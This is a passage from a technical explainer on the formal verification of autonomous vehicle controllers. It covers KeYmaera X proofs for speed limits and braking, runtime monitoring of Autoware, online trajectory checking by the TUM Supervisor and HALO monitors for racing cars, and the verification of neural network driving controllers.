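In the proof, *b* should therefore be the weakest braking the car will ever have. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, do this for a car that follows another on a motorway. In their model, the braking force may vary during the drive between a guaranteed minimum and a possible maximum, and the reaction time may vary up to a fixed bound. The safety condition uses only the minimum braking force, even when the car is braking harder. This loses time on a racetrack, where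 a planner that assumed 6 m/s² everywhere would brake 164 metres earlier than necessary on a dry straight.

Prebet and colleagues, who mainly study a neural controller, also found crashes caused by simulation error rather than a flaw in their proof. In 221 simulated runs, the car crashed despite making an emergency stop from a state they had proved safe. The simulator calculated the motion in short steps, and rounding between steps caused the collisions. These crashes disappeared with finer steps.

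### Variable speed limits on a motorway

*Towards Formal Verification of Freeway Traffic Control* (Mitsch, Loos and Platzer, 2012) contains a proof for variable speed limits that centres on the braking condition. In the model, a traffic centre sends speed limits to a car on a straight road. Each limit consists of a maximum speed and the position where it begins. The centre may replace the current limit at any time.

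The car may always brake. Before the zone, it may choose any acceleration between −*b* and *A* as long as it passes the test derived above, which the paper writes in a rearranged form. Inside the zone, it may choose any acceleration that cannot take it above the limit before its next decision. If it has stopped, it may remain stopped.

The centre has to pass the same test before it issues a new limit, because it must not demand, for example, that a car slow from 30 to 20 m/s within one metre. It needs to know or estimate the car's position, speed, acceleration, braking power and reaction time. Only the position has to come from the car. For the rest, the centre can use worst-case values such as the general speed limit and the minimum braking power that the law requires, but new limits then begin further ahead than they would need to if the centre knew the real values.

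Mitsch and colleagues proved that a car starting at a safe distance never exceeds the limit after entering the zone, however often the centre issues new limits. A single symbol, equivalent to *T* above, represents the upper bound on the total time for sensing, computing, communication and reaction. The result holds for any value of this bound, but a larger value requires the centre to announce the limit earlier.

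The paper's example is a car that slows from 60 to 50 km/h, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and a possible acceleration of 4 m/s². With strong brakes (9 m/s²), the formula gives a distance of about 7 metres, though the paper prints "about 8 m". With comfortable braking at 2 m/s², the distance grows to just over 26 metres. With a two-second delay, the same gentle braking would require 145 metres, most of it because the car might speed up before it registered the limit.

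If a car reads signs with a camera, the same formula also sets a requirement on the camera. Mitsch and colleagues consider a camera from the research literature, whose developers had tested their sign detector on images 15 to 45 pixels wide. They calculate that a sign half a metre wide would span only 12 pixels at 26 metres, so a car with this camera could not count on recognising the sign early enough to brake comfortably.

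In a second model, an incident such as a traffic jam or a wrong-way driver moves towards the car, and the lower limit must begin before the two can meet. A car doing 30 m/s needs 54 metres to stop at 9 m/s² with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds. If a wrong-way driver approaches at 30 m/s, the car must receive the warning when the two are 163 metres apart, because the other driver covers twice the car's stopping distance while the car is stopping. The final version of this proof took 11,758 automatic steps and 453 manual ones. It also stops the centre from sending a warned car an endless series of new limits, each closer than the last.

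Both models store only one limit at a time. Announcing a new limit further along the road cancels the current one, so the car may legally accelerate until the new zone begins. A real motorway would need a list of limits, and Mitsch and colleagues name sequences of falling limits as future work. The proof also assumes that every message arrives within the delay. It does not cover a yellow flag that takes effect wherever the car is, because such a flag fails the test the centre must pass.

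### From the model to real code: Autoware

The proofs so far concern programs written for the proof. Software in a car is longer and less tidy, and its behavior may not match the model. One solution is to verify the code and the car's motion together. *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (2025) does this for a Java controller that must stop a car before a given point. The program stores distance and speed as whole numbers of hundredths, so the proof must relate these rounded values to the exact ones in the equations of motion.

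In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) instead proved a simplified model safe and then measured how often the real software stayed within it. The software is Autoware, an open-source driving system that companies and researchers also use on real vehicles. The study covers the controller, which computes steering and acceleration from a planned trajectory, so it concerns how closely the car keeps to the planned speed, not whether the plan respects the speed limit.

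Autoware's controller picks a waypoint, which is a point some distance ahead on the trajectory, and steers along the circular arc that leads to it. A separate routine sets the acceleration from the difference between the planned and actual speeds. Ishii first described both as a hybrid program, but the program contained sines and cosines, which KeYmaera X handles badly. The acceleration routine was also so intricate that it remained a black box.

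A simpler model took its place. Ishii adapted it from Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, who had proved that a robot can follow waypoints while keeping to speed limits. In this model the car stays at the origin and the waypoint moves towards it. If the waypoint is *x* metres ahead and *y* metres to the left, and the car drives along an arc of curvature *k*, then

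*x*′ = *v*(*ky* − 1), *y*′ = −*vkx*, *v*′ = *a*.

On a straight path *k* is zero, and the waypoint simply approaches at the car's speed. The model does not contain Autoware's formulas for steering and acceleration. It permits any choice of *k* and *a* that meets two main conditions:

- The waypoint lies in a narrow strip around the arc on which the car is driving. The width of the strip depends on a tolerance ε.
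- The car's speed is already within a target range, or there is enough distance left to bring it into the range before the waypoint.

If the road is straight, the car is too fast, and ε is zero, the second condition becomes (*v* + *aT*)² − *v*<sub>h</sub>² ≤ 2*B*(*x* − *vT* − *aT*²/2), where *v*<sub>h</sub> is the top of the target range and *B* is the braking rate. This is the same as the test for a lower speed limit, except that the waypoint replaces the speed limit sign.

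Ishii proved a safety property and a liveness property in KeYmaera X. The safety property is that the conditions, once true, remain true, and that whenever the car is within ε of the waypoint, its speed is in the target range. The liveness property is that from any state the model can reach, as long as the car is moving and the waypoint is ahead, some sequence of accelerations brings the car to the waypoint at the right speed. This does not guarantee that Autoware chooses that sequence. Ishii had to redo the original proofs by Bohrer and colleagues from scratch because they relied on features that KeYmaera X no longer has.

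A further argument, made on paper, connects the model to Autoware. If a drive starts in a state the model allows and every steering and acceleration command meets the conditions, the model covers the whole drive and the safety proof applies to it. The conditions can therefore serve as a monitor. The ModelPlex method derives such monitors automatically from a verified hybrid program. The monitor compares the values before and after each decision to check whether the verified program could have made the same step. Ishii wrote the Autoware monitor by hand in a similar way.

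Ishii had to change the controller to publish the waypoint it was following so that the monitor could use it. The monitor examined recordings after each drive, splitting them into stretches that began at every 50th control step and ended when the car reached the waypoint it had been following at the start. The model assumed at most 0.03 seconds between decisions and accelerations of no more than 1.5 m/s² in either direction.

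The modified Autoware drove 163 routes on a map of Tokyo's Shinjuku district, once in a simple simulator and once in AWSIM, which has a more realistic physics engine. The recordings gave about 2,700 stretches from the simple simulator and 2,000 from AWSIM. The table shows the results for tolerances of 0.2 metres in position and 0.8 m/s in speed. "Reached" means the car came within both tolerances of the waypoint.

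| Outcome | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions not met at the start | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| All conditions met, waypoint reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| All conditions met, waypoint missed | 0% | 0% |
| A condition violated, waypoint reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| A condition violated, waypoint missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |

The zeros held for every combination of tolerances that Ishii tried. The model predicts them, because a car that keeps moving forward while the waypoint stays inside the strip has to pass close to the waypoint. They confirm that the monitor and the model are consistent with each other, but reveal little about Autoware. The other rows show that the proof covers about 84 per cent of the stretches in the simple simulator and 77 per cent in AWSIM, and guarantees nothing for the rest. False alarms were rare, at about 1 per cent.

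Stricter tolerances reduced coverage. With a tolerance of 0.05 metres instead of 0.2, the car met all the conditions and reached the waypoint in only 64 per cent of the stretches in the simple simulator and 44 per cent in AWSIM. Looser tolerances helped little, and a very loose speed tolerance produced more false alarms. Ishii concludes that Autoware's real accuracy is about 0.2 to 0.4 metres in position and 0.8 m/s in speed.

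The recordings also contradicted one of the assumptions. The controller's settings should have limited its acceleration commands to 1 m/s² in either direction, but larger values occurred. Ishii had chosen the bound of 1.5 m/s² to include most of them, but some reached 2.5 m/s², and each of these violated a condition of the model. A proof alone would not have revealed this, because it assumes that the bound holds.

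For a speed limit, the most useful result is 0.8 m/s (2.9 km/h), because a planner that relies on this controller should plan at least that far below the limit. However, this margin was measured in simulated drives and did not hold in all of them. Nineteen AWSIM routes produced no recordings because planning or control failed, and Ishii could not establish why. The failures were more common on sharp bends. An earlier version of the study counted 41 failed AWSIM routes. Ishii attributed this to a probable fault in running the experiments and repeated those drives.

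Racing software can use the same kind of model. *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-Following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor tested in a racing-car simulator. The monitor allows a temporary loss of the long-term guarantee, provided that the car remains safe in the short term and can recover.

### Valid proofs of faulty controllers

The Autoware recordings exposed a false assumption, but a reasonable assumption can also hide a fault in the controller. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a safety controller that has to stop a car before it reaches a stationary obstacle. An ordinary driving program requests an acceleration, and the safety controller either passes the request on or replaces it with hard braking.

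No controller can stop for an obstacle that appears directly in front of a moving car, so the model has to exclude that case. At the start of each cycle, the model assigns the obstacle an arbitrary position, and a test discards every position closer than the car's braking distance. The safety controller has a serious fault because it checks only whether the car could reach the obstacle during the next cycle and ignores the distance the car needs to stop afterwards.

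In their example, the car stands one metre in front of an obstacle. A cycle lasts one second, the car can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the model assumes it can brake at 3 m/s². At full acceleration the car would travel exactly one metre in the cycle, so the safety controller allows the driving program's request for 1.8 m/s². One second later the car is 0.1 metres from the obstacle and moving at 1.8 m/s. It needs 0.54 metres to stop, so a real car would hit the obstacle.

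In the model, the next cycle begins with a new position for the obstacle. The test discards all positions less than 0.54 metres ahead, including the one where the obstacle was standing. The obstacle therefore has to jump forward by at least 0.44 metres, and it jumps again whenever the car comes too close. This is why KeYmaera X correctly proves that the car in this model never hits anything.

A speed-limit proof would make the same error if its model moved the sign farther down the road whenever a car was too fast to obey it. The motorway model by Mitsch and colleagues avoids this because the traffic centre may always leave the limit where it is, even if the car can no longer comply. The proof must therefore show that the car never reaches a state in which it cannot comply.

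Selvaraj and colleagues prevent the error by having the user prove an extra condition along with the main claim. In every state that satisfies the invariant, the model must allow the obstacle to stay where it is. The invariant in the faulty proof, which required only that the car had not yet passed the obstacle, fails this condition. The braking-distance invariant with *u* = 0 meets it, but the faulty controller does not preserve that invariant, so the proof correctly fails. The corrected controller adds the stopping distance to its test. In the example, it requires 1 + 2²/(2 × 3), or 1.67 metres, before it allows any acceleration, and the car stays where it is.

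Assumptions can also be so strong that they guarantee safety without the safety controller. In another version of the model, the driving program never requests an acceleration that would take the car further in one cycle than its current braking distance. Since the obstacle is always beyond that distance, the car cannot hit it within a cycle whatever the safety controller does, so the same faulty controller passes again. A common precaution is to prove that at least one run of the model satisfies the requirement, which rules out contradictory assumptions, but this model passes that check too. Repeating the proof without the safety controller is more revealing. If the proof still succeeds, the assumptions alone are enough to guarantee the requirement, and the original proof is not evidence that the controller works.

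A runtime monitor would not prevent a collision in the example with the retreating obstacle. The controller would accelerate towards the obstacle before the monitor could detect that the obstacle had not moved, and by then the car would have to brake at more than 16 m/s² to stop in time.

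## Checking each plan while the car drives

A proof about a planner covers only the version that the engineers proved, and racing teams change their planners often. Online verification checks each trajectory while the car drives instead of proving the planner. A second program tests the trajectory before the controller receives it and blocks it if it fails. This checker can be much simpler than the planner because it only has to test one list of positions and speeds, not find a good trajectory. If the checker works correctly, the car will not carry out an unsafe plan even if the planner has faults.

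*Online Verification Enabling Approval of Driving Functions* (Stahl and Diermeyer, 2021) describes the Supervisor, a checker that the Technical University of Munich developed for driverless race cars in Roborace. It sits between the trajectory planner and the controller. Its code is public under the name Trajectory Supervisor.

### Two trajectories in every cycle

Rejecting a trajectory leaves the controller with nothing to follow, so the planner has to supply two trajectories in every cycle. The *performance trajectory* is the one the planner wants to drive, for instance past an opponent. The *emergency trajectory* brings the car to a standstill. According to Trajectory Supervisor's *Basics*, the Supervisor checks both and then chooses as follows:

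| Performance trajectory | Emergency trajectory | What the car drives |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | The performance trajectory |
| Unsafe | Safe | The new emergency trajectory |
| Safe | Unsafe | The last emergency trajectory that passed |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | The last emergency trajectory that passed |

In the third row, the car does not drive the performance trajectory even though it has passed. If the car drove it and the planner then failed, the car would have no approved way to stop.

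We can argue by induction that this loop keeps the car safe, as we did for the toy speed controller. The invariant is that at every planning step the car is on an approved emergency trajectory, which it could follow to a safe stop. The planner must supply such a trajectory at the start, and the software raises an error if it does not, according to Trajectory Supervisor's *trajectory_supervisor.supervisor module*. In each later cycle, if both new trajectories pass, the car drives the performance trajectory for one cycle. The new emergency trajectory begins with the same stretch, so the car is still on it when the cycle ends. If either trajectory fails, the car follows an approved emergency trajectory and stays on it. The invariant therefore holds after every cycle, however long the race.

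The argument holds only if the two trajectories are identical for at least as long as the Supervisor takes to react. Suppose instead the performance trajectory accelerates from 76 m/s at 3 m/s², while the emergency trajectory brakes at 10 m/s² from the first instant. The planner crashes, and the Supervisor detects this 0.1 seconds later. By then the car is faster and further along than the emergency trajectory allows, and it stops about 10 metres beyond the approved stopping point. The published code does not check that the trajectories start out identical and leaves this to the user.

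The induction also assumes that a stationary car is safe. The Supervisor tests only whether the car is stationary at the last point of the trajectory. Trajectory Supervisor's *SupMod Safe End State* warns that stopping on the track may be unsafe in a real race or on a motorway. It was unsafe in the 2025 Abu Dhabi final.

### Grip, rules and the speed limit

The Supervisor has separate modules, and a trajectory must pass every module that is switched on for it. Some modules check the trajectory against fixed conditions, such as the track boundaries, the grip of the tyres and the rules of the event. Others compare it with the possible movements of nearby cars.

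Trajectory Supervisor's *SupMod Friction* explains the grip test. For each point of the trajectory, the module computes the sideways acceleration from speed and curvature, and combines it with the acceleration or braking along the path. It accounts for air resistance, which helps slow a braking car without using grip. If the combined value exceeds the limit at any point, the trajectory fails.

A car doing 60 m/s in a corner with a radius of 300 metres needs 60²/300, or 12 m/s², of acceleration just to turn. If the limit is 13 m/s² in each direction and the combined limit forms a circle, √(13² − 12²), or 5 m/s², remains for braking. The user can also choose a more cautious diamond shape, which leaves only 13 − 12, or 1 m/s². A trajectory that brakes at 4 m/s² in this corner therefore passes with the circle and fails with the diamond, so the result depends on the chosen shape as well as the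 measured grip.

Trajectory Supervisor's rule module, *SupMod Rules*, lists three example rules: the car must not exceed the maximum speed set for the event or by race control, must not reverse, and must not brake harder than the organisers permit. The module does not cover rules about other cars.

Applied literally, the speed check can trigger an emergency stop when race control lowers the limit. If a yellow flag cuts the limit from 170 to 65 mph while the car is travelling at 170 mph, both new trajectories fail because they start above the new limit. The Supervisor falls back on the last approved emergency trajectory, and the car brakes towards a standstill until it is below 65 mph and a new pair can pass. The car obeys the flag, but it brakes this way even if other cars are close behind. An engineer could avoid this by checking each point against the falling ramp for the yellow flag instead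 of the final limit. An engineer could also switch off the speed check for emergency trajectories, which the software allows. The car would still make an emergency stop, but along a new trajectory that takes current traffic into account.

### Where another car could be

A plan specifies where the planner's car will be in two seconds, but not where an opponent will be. A *reachable set* contains every position the opponent could physically occupy at a given time. If the planner's car stays out of that set at every moment, the two cars cannot collide, whatever the opponent does.

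Computing the exact set is slow, so the Supervisor uses a larger one that is easier to calculate. After *t* seconds, a car that can accelerate at up to 13 m/s² in any direction will be within ½ × 13 × *t*² metres of the point it would reach at constant velocity. This radius is 6.5 metres after one second and 26 metres after two, by which time the set is wider than a racetrack. Two options in the software shrink the set by accounting for how tightly a car can turn or whether it would hit a wall.

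Even so, the sets soon rule out most racing. Suppose an opponent follows the car at the same speed, 10 metres behind, and the car's emergency trajectory has it braking at 10 m/s². If the opponent keeps its speed, it closes the gap in 1.4 seconds, so its reachable set overlaps the emergency trajectory. The Supervisor would have to reject every emergency stop while another car was close behind.

Stahl and Diermeyer solve this with *rule-based* reachable sets, which leave out whatever the rules forbid the opponent to do. For example, a rule that makes the rear car responsible for keeping its distance removes the rear-end collision from the opponent's set, so the emergency trajectory passes. Another rule, from Trajectory Supervisor's documentation (*SupMod Rule Reach Sets*), requires a car partly alongside another to leave it at least one vehicle width of track. The software describes such rules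 in a temporal logic that refers to past events and tests which of them apply. For each rule that applies, it cuts a "deletion patch" out of the opponent's reachable set. The trajectory fails if the car overlaps the remaining set at any time step.

The rules also limit the Supervisor's guarantee to collisions that would be the car's own fault, so a following car that ignores the rule can still hit it. The software also decides which rules apply now and assumes that they apply throughout the trajectory. If the car is alongside an opponent now but drops back within a second, the opponent will no longer have to leave room. The patch stays in place, however, so the Supervisor may approve a trajectory into space that the opponent is by then entitled to use.

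The Supervisor also assumes that the list of surrounding cars is correct. A car missing from the list has no reachable set, so the Supervisor will approve a trajectory that goes through it. The documentation recommends giving the Supervisor the same list that the planner used, which keeps the two consistent but means that one perception error affects both. If the list is older than the trajectory, a helper function moves each car forward at constant speed, which estimates the car's position but does not bound it. For example, an opponent that has braked at 10 m/s² for 0.3 seconds is 0.45 metres closer than estimated. The speed check also depends on correct input. If the flag is yellow but the Supervisor's input still says green, the Supervisor will approve 170 mph.

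### How well the Supervisor works

In 2020 the Munich team tested an early version on 32 artificial critical scenarios and on logged data from a real vehicle, where it raised no false alarms. Thirty-two scenarios is a small sample. Even a checker that caught all of 32 randomly chosen faults could still miss up to about 9 per cent of faults overall (at 95 per cent confidence), and engineers who write scenarios tend to include faults they have already thought of. In 2021 Stahl and Diermeyer tested the version with rule-based reachable sets on further scenarios with injected faults and on data from real runs, and reported that it was effective and fast enough for real-time use.

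The absence of false alarms matters because the Supervisor checks 50 pairs of trajectories a second. An error rate of one in 100,000 would produce nearly two false alarms an hour. An isolated false alarm would do little harm, however. If the two trajectories share their first 0.1 seconds, the Supervisor can reject four pairs in a row before the car moves any differently. The car starts to brake only when the fifth fails too, so only long runs of false alarms cause needless stops.

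### The same method on the road

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) apply online verification to road traffic in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*. They require *legal safety*, which means that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey the traffic rules. As in Munich's racing software, the checker verifies each intended trajectory and holds a fallback ready. They tested it in critical urban scenarios recorded in real traffic. The car executed only safe trajectories, even in a test with a planner that was unaware of other road users. This is strong evidence that safety does not depend on the planner, but it does not show that the car would drive well, since a planner that ignores traffic presumably triggers the fallback often.

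*An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, by Pek, Koschi and Althoff, covers measurement errors more fully than the Supervisor does. Its verification includes uncertain measurements and disturbances to the car's own motion. If a sensor locates another car to within half a metre, for example, that car's reachable set can start from every position in that range. This accounts for inaccurate detections but not missing ones. Pek and Althoff also ran the method in real time on a BMW 7 Series test car.

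Legal safety depends on how closely people follow the law. In the motorway recordings that Maierhofer and colleagues analysed, about 22 per cent of vehicles broke the maximum-speed rule, so a prediction that assumes every driver keeps to the limit would regularly be wrong. Engineers can drop that assumption, but the reachable sets then grow and the car has to drive more cautiously.

Rejecting a whole plan is also a crude response to a small breach of a traffic rule. Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024) instead repair the planned trajectory in real time. In one of their experiments with a real car, the original plan would have taken the car past a stop line without stopping, and the repaired plan made it stop at the line for the required time. Repair also suits speed limits, because a program can often keep the path and lower the speeds along it.

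### Certifying the checker instead of the planner

A checker could also make a driverless car easier to approve. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, grades safety requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, the strictest. A planner that uses heuristics or machine learning is hard to certify because the standard assumes a traceable design and predictable behaviour. But engineers may split a requirement between independent components. A Supervisor certified to level D can then take on the safety requirement while the planner remains uncertified.

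The published Supervisor is not ready for this role because it is written in Python and has had no certified safety validation. *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving: A Real-Time Safeguarding Concept for Motion Planning Algorithms* (Moller, Neher and colleagues, 2025) brings it closer to ready by moving a new version to a separate processor with a real-time operating system, so that a crash or overload on the main computer cannot stop the Supervisor.

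They also added a time safeguard, because a planner can fail by delivering nothing, and a checker that only evaluates the trajectories it receives would not detect this. The new version waits a fixed maximum time for the next trajectory and issues a negative verdict if none arrives. Moller and colleagues cite a benchmark of 100 milliseconds for an autonomous vehicle's response time. A car at 76 m/s covers 7.6 metres in that time.

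The real-time processor was better suited to the task than a fast desktop processor, although it was slower on average. It took 1.1 milliseconds per trajectory on average and 1.2 at most, while the desktop processor averaged 0.17 milliseconds but once took 1.5. A safety argument has to use the worst case, and a worst case close to the average is easier to trust. The timing of messages between the two computers was less regular, and delays grew when network traffic was heavy.

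These times do not include a collision check, because the small processor could not run a full one. The prototype tests acceleration, curvature and similar limits. It uses speed only to score trajectories, so one above the desired speed scores worse but can still pass. A speed limit would need its own pass/fail test, which is easy to add. The prototype also had no fallback. When Moller and colleagues inserted gaps between recorded trajectories, it detected and logged them but took no further action.

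### Running a model checker on board

A car could use a model checker to explore many possible manoeuvres instead of checking one finished trajectory. The main obstacle is the time this takes. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (Chandler, Porr and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that connected the model checker SPIN to a simulated car overtaking in heavy traffic. The check took about 20 milliseconds, but compiling the model and exchanging messages brought the total delay to about three seconds, in which a car travelling at 76 m/s covers 228 metres.

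Chandler and colleagues avoided the compilation step by writing a small model checker directly into the code of a wheeled robot that runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. When the robot's laser scanner detects an obstacle, the program builds a model of the immediate surroundings with a few possible sequences of turns and straight stretches. The checker then tries to prove that no sequence avoids the obstacles. If one does, the checker returns it as a counterexample, and the robot uses it as its plan. The robot got past obstacles and out of dead ends more efficiently than one that planned a single step ahead.

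The model stays small because it covers only a snapshot of the surroundings and contains no loops. The method assumes that nothing else moves, that the robot carries out its turns within a set tolerance and that the scanner's errors stay within a known bound. The first assumption rules out racing against other cars. A model of flags and speed commands would be about as small, so a car could check it on board, though engineers can check it completely before the race.

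### When the data stop arriving

The Munich Supervisor leaves lost messages to a separate monitor. HALO, the set of monitors by Harder and colleagues, includes some of this kind, which stop the car after these limits:

| Missing data | Time limit | Distance at 40 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Race flags | 25 s | 1,000 m |
| Contact with the team's base station | 10 s | 400 m |
| Satellite position | 0.5 s | 20 m |

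The car also stops if the standard deviation of its satellite position exceeds 35 centimetres, since it could then hit a wall or be in the wrong lane during an overtake.

In all these cases the car makes a *graceful stop*. The monitor sets the target speed to zero and keeps it there until five seconds have passed without a new stop request. An emergency stop would lock the brakes, which could make the car spin at racing speed. If the software that performs the graceful stop has crashed, another monitor sends the zero target speed. If the speed controller has crashed too, this monitor applies the brakes moderately. Someone has to shut off the engine only if the link to the brakes has failed.

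The limit for flags can be as long as 25 seconds because the team can still stop the car by radio from the pits. If both links fail at once, the car begins to stop after 10 seconds. If the team does not react, race control has no backup, and the car may pass an accident at full speed and drive on for a kilometre.

A shorter limit on time without flag data would catch a missed flag sooner but cause more needless stops. Suppose a track has a 400-metre stretch without reception. The car crosses it in 10 seconds at 40 m/s, but needs almost 14 seconds at 65 mph (29 m/s), its speed under a yellow flag. With a 12-second limit, a car under a yellow flag would begin to stop inside the stretch, where it might never receive the message that lets it continue. Since the car knows its position, a better monitor could allow long silences only on stretches with known poor reception and act within two or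 three seconds elsewhere. The car that Harder and colleagues describe stops when it lacks flag data, even if it is alone on the track and could safely drive on.

HALO makes a similar trade-off with distance readings when overtaking. After a pass, the car must be 30 metres ahead before it returns to the racing line. In one recorded run, the perception software several times reported the opponent safely behind when it was not, and a car that acted on the first such reading would have pulled across too early. HALO therefore waits until at least *n* of the last *k* readings show enough distance. If each reading had an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least 8 of 10 were wrong would be about 4 in 10 million. The real risk is higher because errors tend to come in runs, as whatever hides the opponent from one scan may hide it from the next. Waiting for more readings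 lowers the risk but leaves less time to complete the pass.

### Alarms that come after the violation

The Supervisor rejects a plan before the car drives it. A monitor that compares the measured speed with the limit reacts only when the car is already too fast, so it cannot guarantee that the car obeys the limit. It can guarantee that violations stay small and short. Suppose that the monitor runs every 0.01 seconds, the brakes respond 0.3 seconds later, and the car accelerates at no more than 3 m/s² in the meantime. The speed then exceeds the limit by at most 0.31 × 3, or 0.93 m/s. If the car brakes at 2 m/s², it is back within the limit after another 0.47 seconds. With speeds in m/s, the monitor guarantees the overshoot rule

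G(*v* ≤ *v*<sub>max</sub> + 0.93) ∧ G F<sub>[0,0.8]</sub>(*v* ≤ *v*<sub>max</sub>),

provided that the limit stays constant and the speed measurement is exact. An engineer who needs strict compliance can set the alarm 0.93 m/s below the limit, and the same monitor then prevents the violation. Every monitor of this kind needs such a margin if the harm is irreversible. An alarm that sounds when two cars touch is of no use, so a distance monitor has to react while the car can still brake.

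## Learned planners

In the planners described so far, an engineer can find the speed rule in the code, for instance in the University of Virginia car's lookup table. A neural network has no such table and instead passes its inputs through layers of simple units called neurons, with its behaviour depending on numerical weights that a training program adjusts. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which one network turns raw camera images and other sensor data directly into steering and acceleration commands. With enough training data, such networks respond appropriately to construction zones and emergency vehicles without being programmed to.

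Even a network with a single neuron can hide its speed limit. Suppose it sets the acceleration, in m/s², to

*a* = 2 − 0.5 · max(0, *v* − 24),

where *v* is the speed in m/s and the "max" term is the neuron. The car speeds up until *a* falls to zero, which happens at 28 m/s. That is the car's effective speed limit, but the number 28 appears nowhere in the formula. In a larger network the effective limit depends on every other input too, so it might be 28 m/s on an empty road and 33 m/s behind a white van.

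An engineer can still prove that this tiny network obeys a limit of 30 m/s. If the network runs every 0.1 seconds, the car gains at most 0.2 m/s between runs, so it can exceed the limit only from a speed above 29.8 m/s. In that range the neuron is active and the formula becomes *a* = 14 − 0.5*v*, which is between −0.9 and −1, so the car slows down. Larger networks are harder to verify because they have more cases. Each neuron of this type is either active or inactive, so 32 of them have over four billion combinations, although many can never occur.

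Training can make violations of the rule rarer, but nothing in the trained network prevents them. A network that imitates human drivers also imitates their speeding. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a second stage of training that rewards compliance with parts of the UK Highway Code. The speed rule takes the lowest of four limits, for road layout, other road users, weather and visibility. On simulator data not used in training, the network's overall pass rate for the rules rose from 92.9 to 97.6 per cent.

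Engineers can apply formal methods to a learned planner in three ways. They can prove that a model of the trained network and the car's motion meets a requirement in every run. They can let the network propose actions and have a verified program reject the bad ones, so that the guarantee doesn't depend on the network. Or they can run the network many times and check the recordings against formal rules, which at best gives an upper limit on how often the network breaks them.

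### A small racing car

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) tried to prove that a racing car steered by a neural network never hits a wall. The car, known as F1/10, is a tenth of normal size. It drives through hallways that form a square, so every turn is a 90-degree right turn. Its only sensor is a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each of up to 1,081 rays. The network receives some of these distances and outputs a steering angle ten times a second. The team trained twelve networks that use 21 rays and four more that use 41 or 61.

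The car had to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take one turn. A tool called Verisig converts the network into a hybrid system, combines it with a model of the car and the LiDAR, and computes the reachable set. The approximation error grows as the calculation proceeds, so the team split the 20-centimetre-wide starting area into slices no wider than half a centimetre and verified each one separately.

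Verisig proved the requirement for ten of the twelve networks. Each network needed 40 to 100 slices, and a slice took 1 to 6.5 hours on average. A full proof used roughly 50 to 470 hours of processor time, although many slices could run in parallel. Calculations for the network took only about a tenth of this time. Those for the car and the LiDAR took the rest, because a ray near a corner may hit any of several walls, and each possibility needs its own calculation. With 41 rays, Verisig finished 98 of 100 slices for the smaller network and failed on the larger one. It failed on both networks with 61 rays.

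The team then ran each of the twelve networks on the real car, ten times with most of the hallway's reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them exposed:

| Networks | Runs without a crash, surfaces covered | Runs without a crash, surfaces exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten verified | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| Two unverified | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

With shiny surfaces exposed, one verified network crashed in all ten runs, while one unverified network crashed in only two. The main cause was the LiDAR, which reports open space when a ray bounces off a shiny surface. The model used for verification does not include such rays. Ivanov and colleagues regard the results with covered surfaces as evidence that verification is correlated with safe behaviour, but the unverified networks did just as well in those runs. The training algorithm predicted crashes better than verification did. With exposed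 surfaces, networks trained with the newer of two algorithms avoided a crash in 50 of 60 runs, compared with 22 of 60 for the older one. The team reproduced the crashes in simulation by deleting five rays near the corner, but could not train a network that handled the missing rays.

The study cannot answer any question about speed, because the car drives at constant throttle. With the measured constants, the model of the motor is

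*v*′ = 1.633 × (2.4 − *v*).

The acceleration falls to zero at 2.4 m/s, so a car that starts from rest never exceeds this speed, whatever the network does. With any network, the car would stay within a limit of 2.5 m/s but break a limit of 2 m/s after about a second. A network that also controlled the throttle would need a new proof that covers a wider range of possible speeds at every step.

### A neural highway controller

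The highway-driving network that Prebet and colleagues studied controls speed through three outputs, for braking, holding speed and accelerating. The car takes the action with the highest output value. The proof covers a car following another in a single lane.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) introduced a method for proving that a neural network controller is safe in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. They first used differential dynamic logic to prove that a car never hits the one ahead if it chooses only accelerations that pass a distance test and otherwise brakes. From this model they derived a formula for whether an action is permitted in a given state. The network is safe if its action satisfies the formula in every state that the model's invariant allows. A successful proof holds for a drive of any length, whereas the F1/10 proofs cover only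 seven seconds.

Prebet and colleagues trained two networks, and both failed verification. For the first, the verification tool took 3.6 hours to find 14,917 regions of states in which the network chose a forbidden action. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all avoidable by braking, and 3,593 when the car ahead made an emergency stop. Cars in the simulator rarely brake that hard, so the network had little chance to learn from such situations.

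The second network was trained with cars that often made emergency stops. It completed 1,000 test runs without a crash, but the tool found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations started in these regions produced thousands of crashes. The safety proof therefore applies to the distance test, and the search for counterexamples showed that neither network satisfies that test.

The work also exposed a fault in the simulator's default settings, which the networks supplied with the case study had used. Under these settings, the "brake" action lowers a reference speed by one step, and the car then adjusts its speed towards the new reference. If the car is doing 10 m/s and the reference is 20 m/s, "brake" lowers the reference to 15 m/s and the car accelerates. The supplied networks therefore did not match the written specification, and Prebet and colleagues had to train their own.

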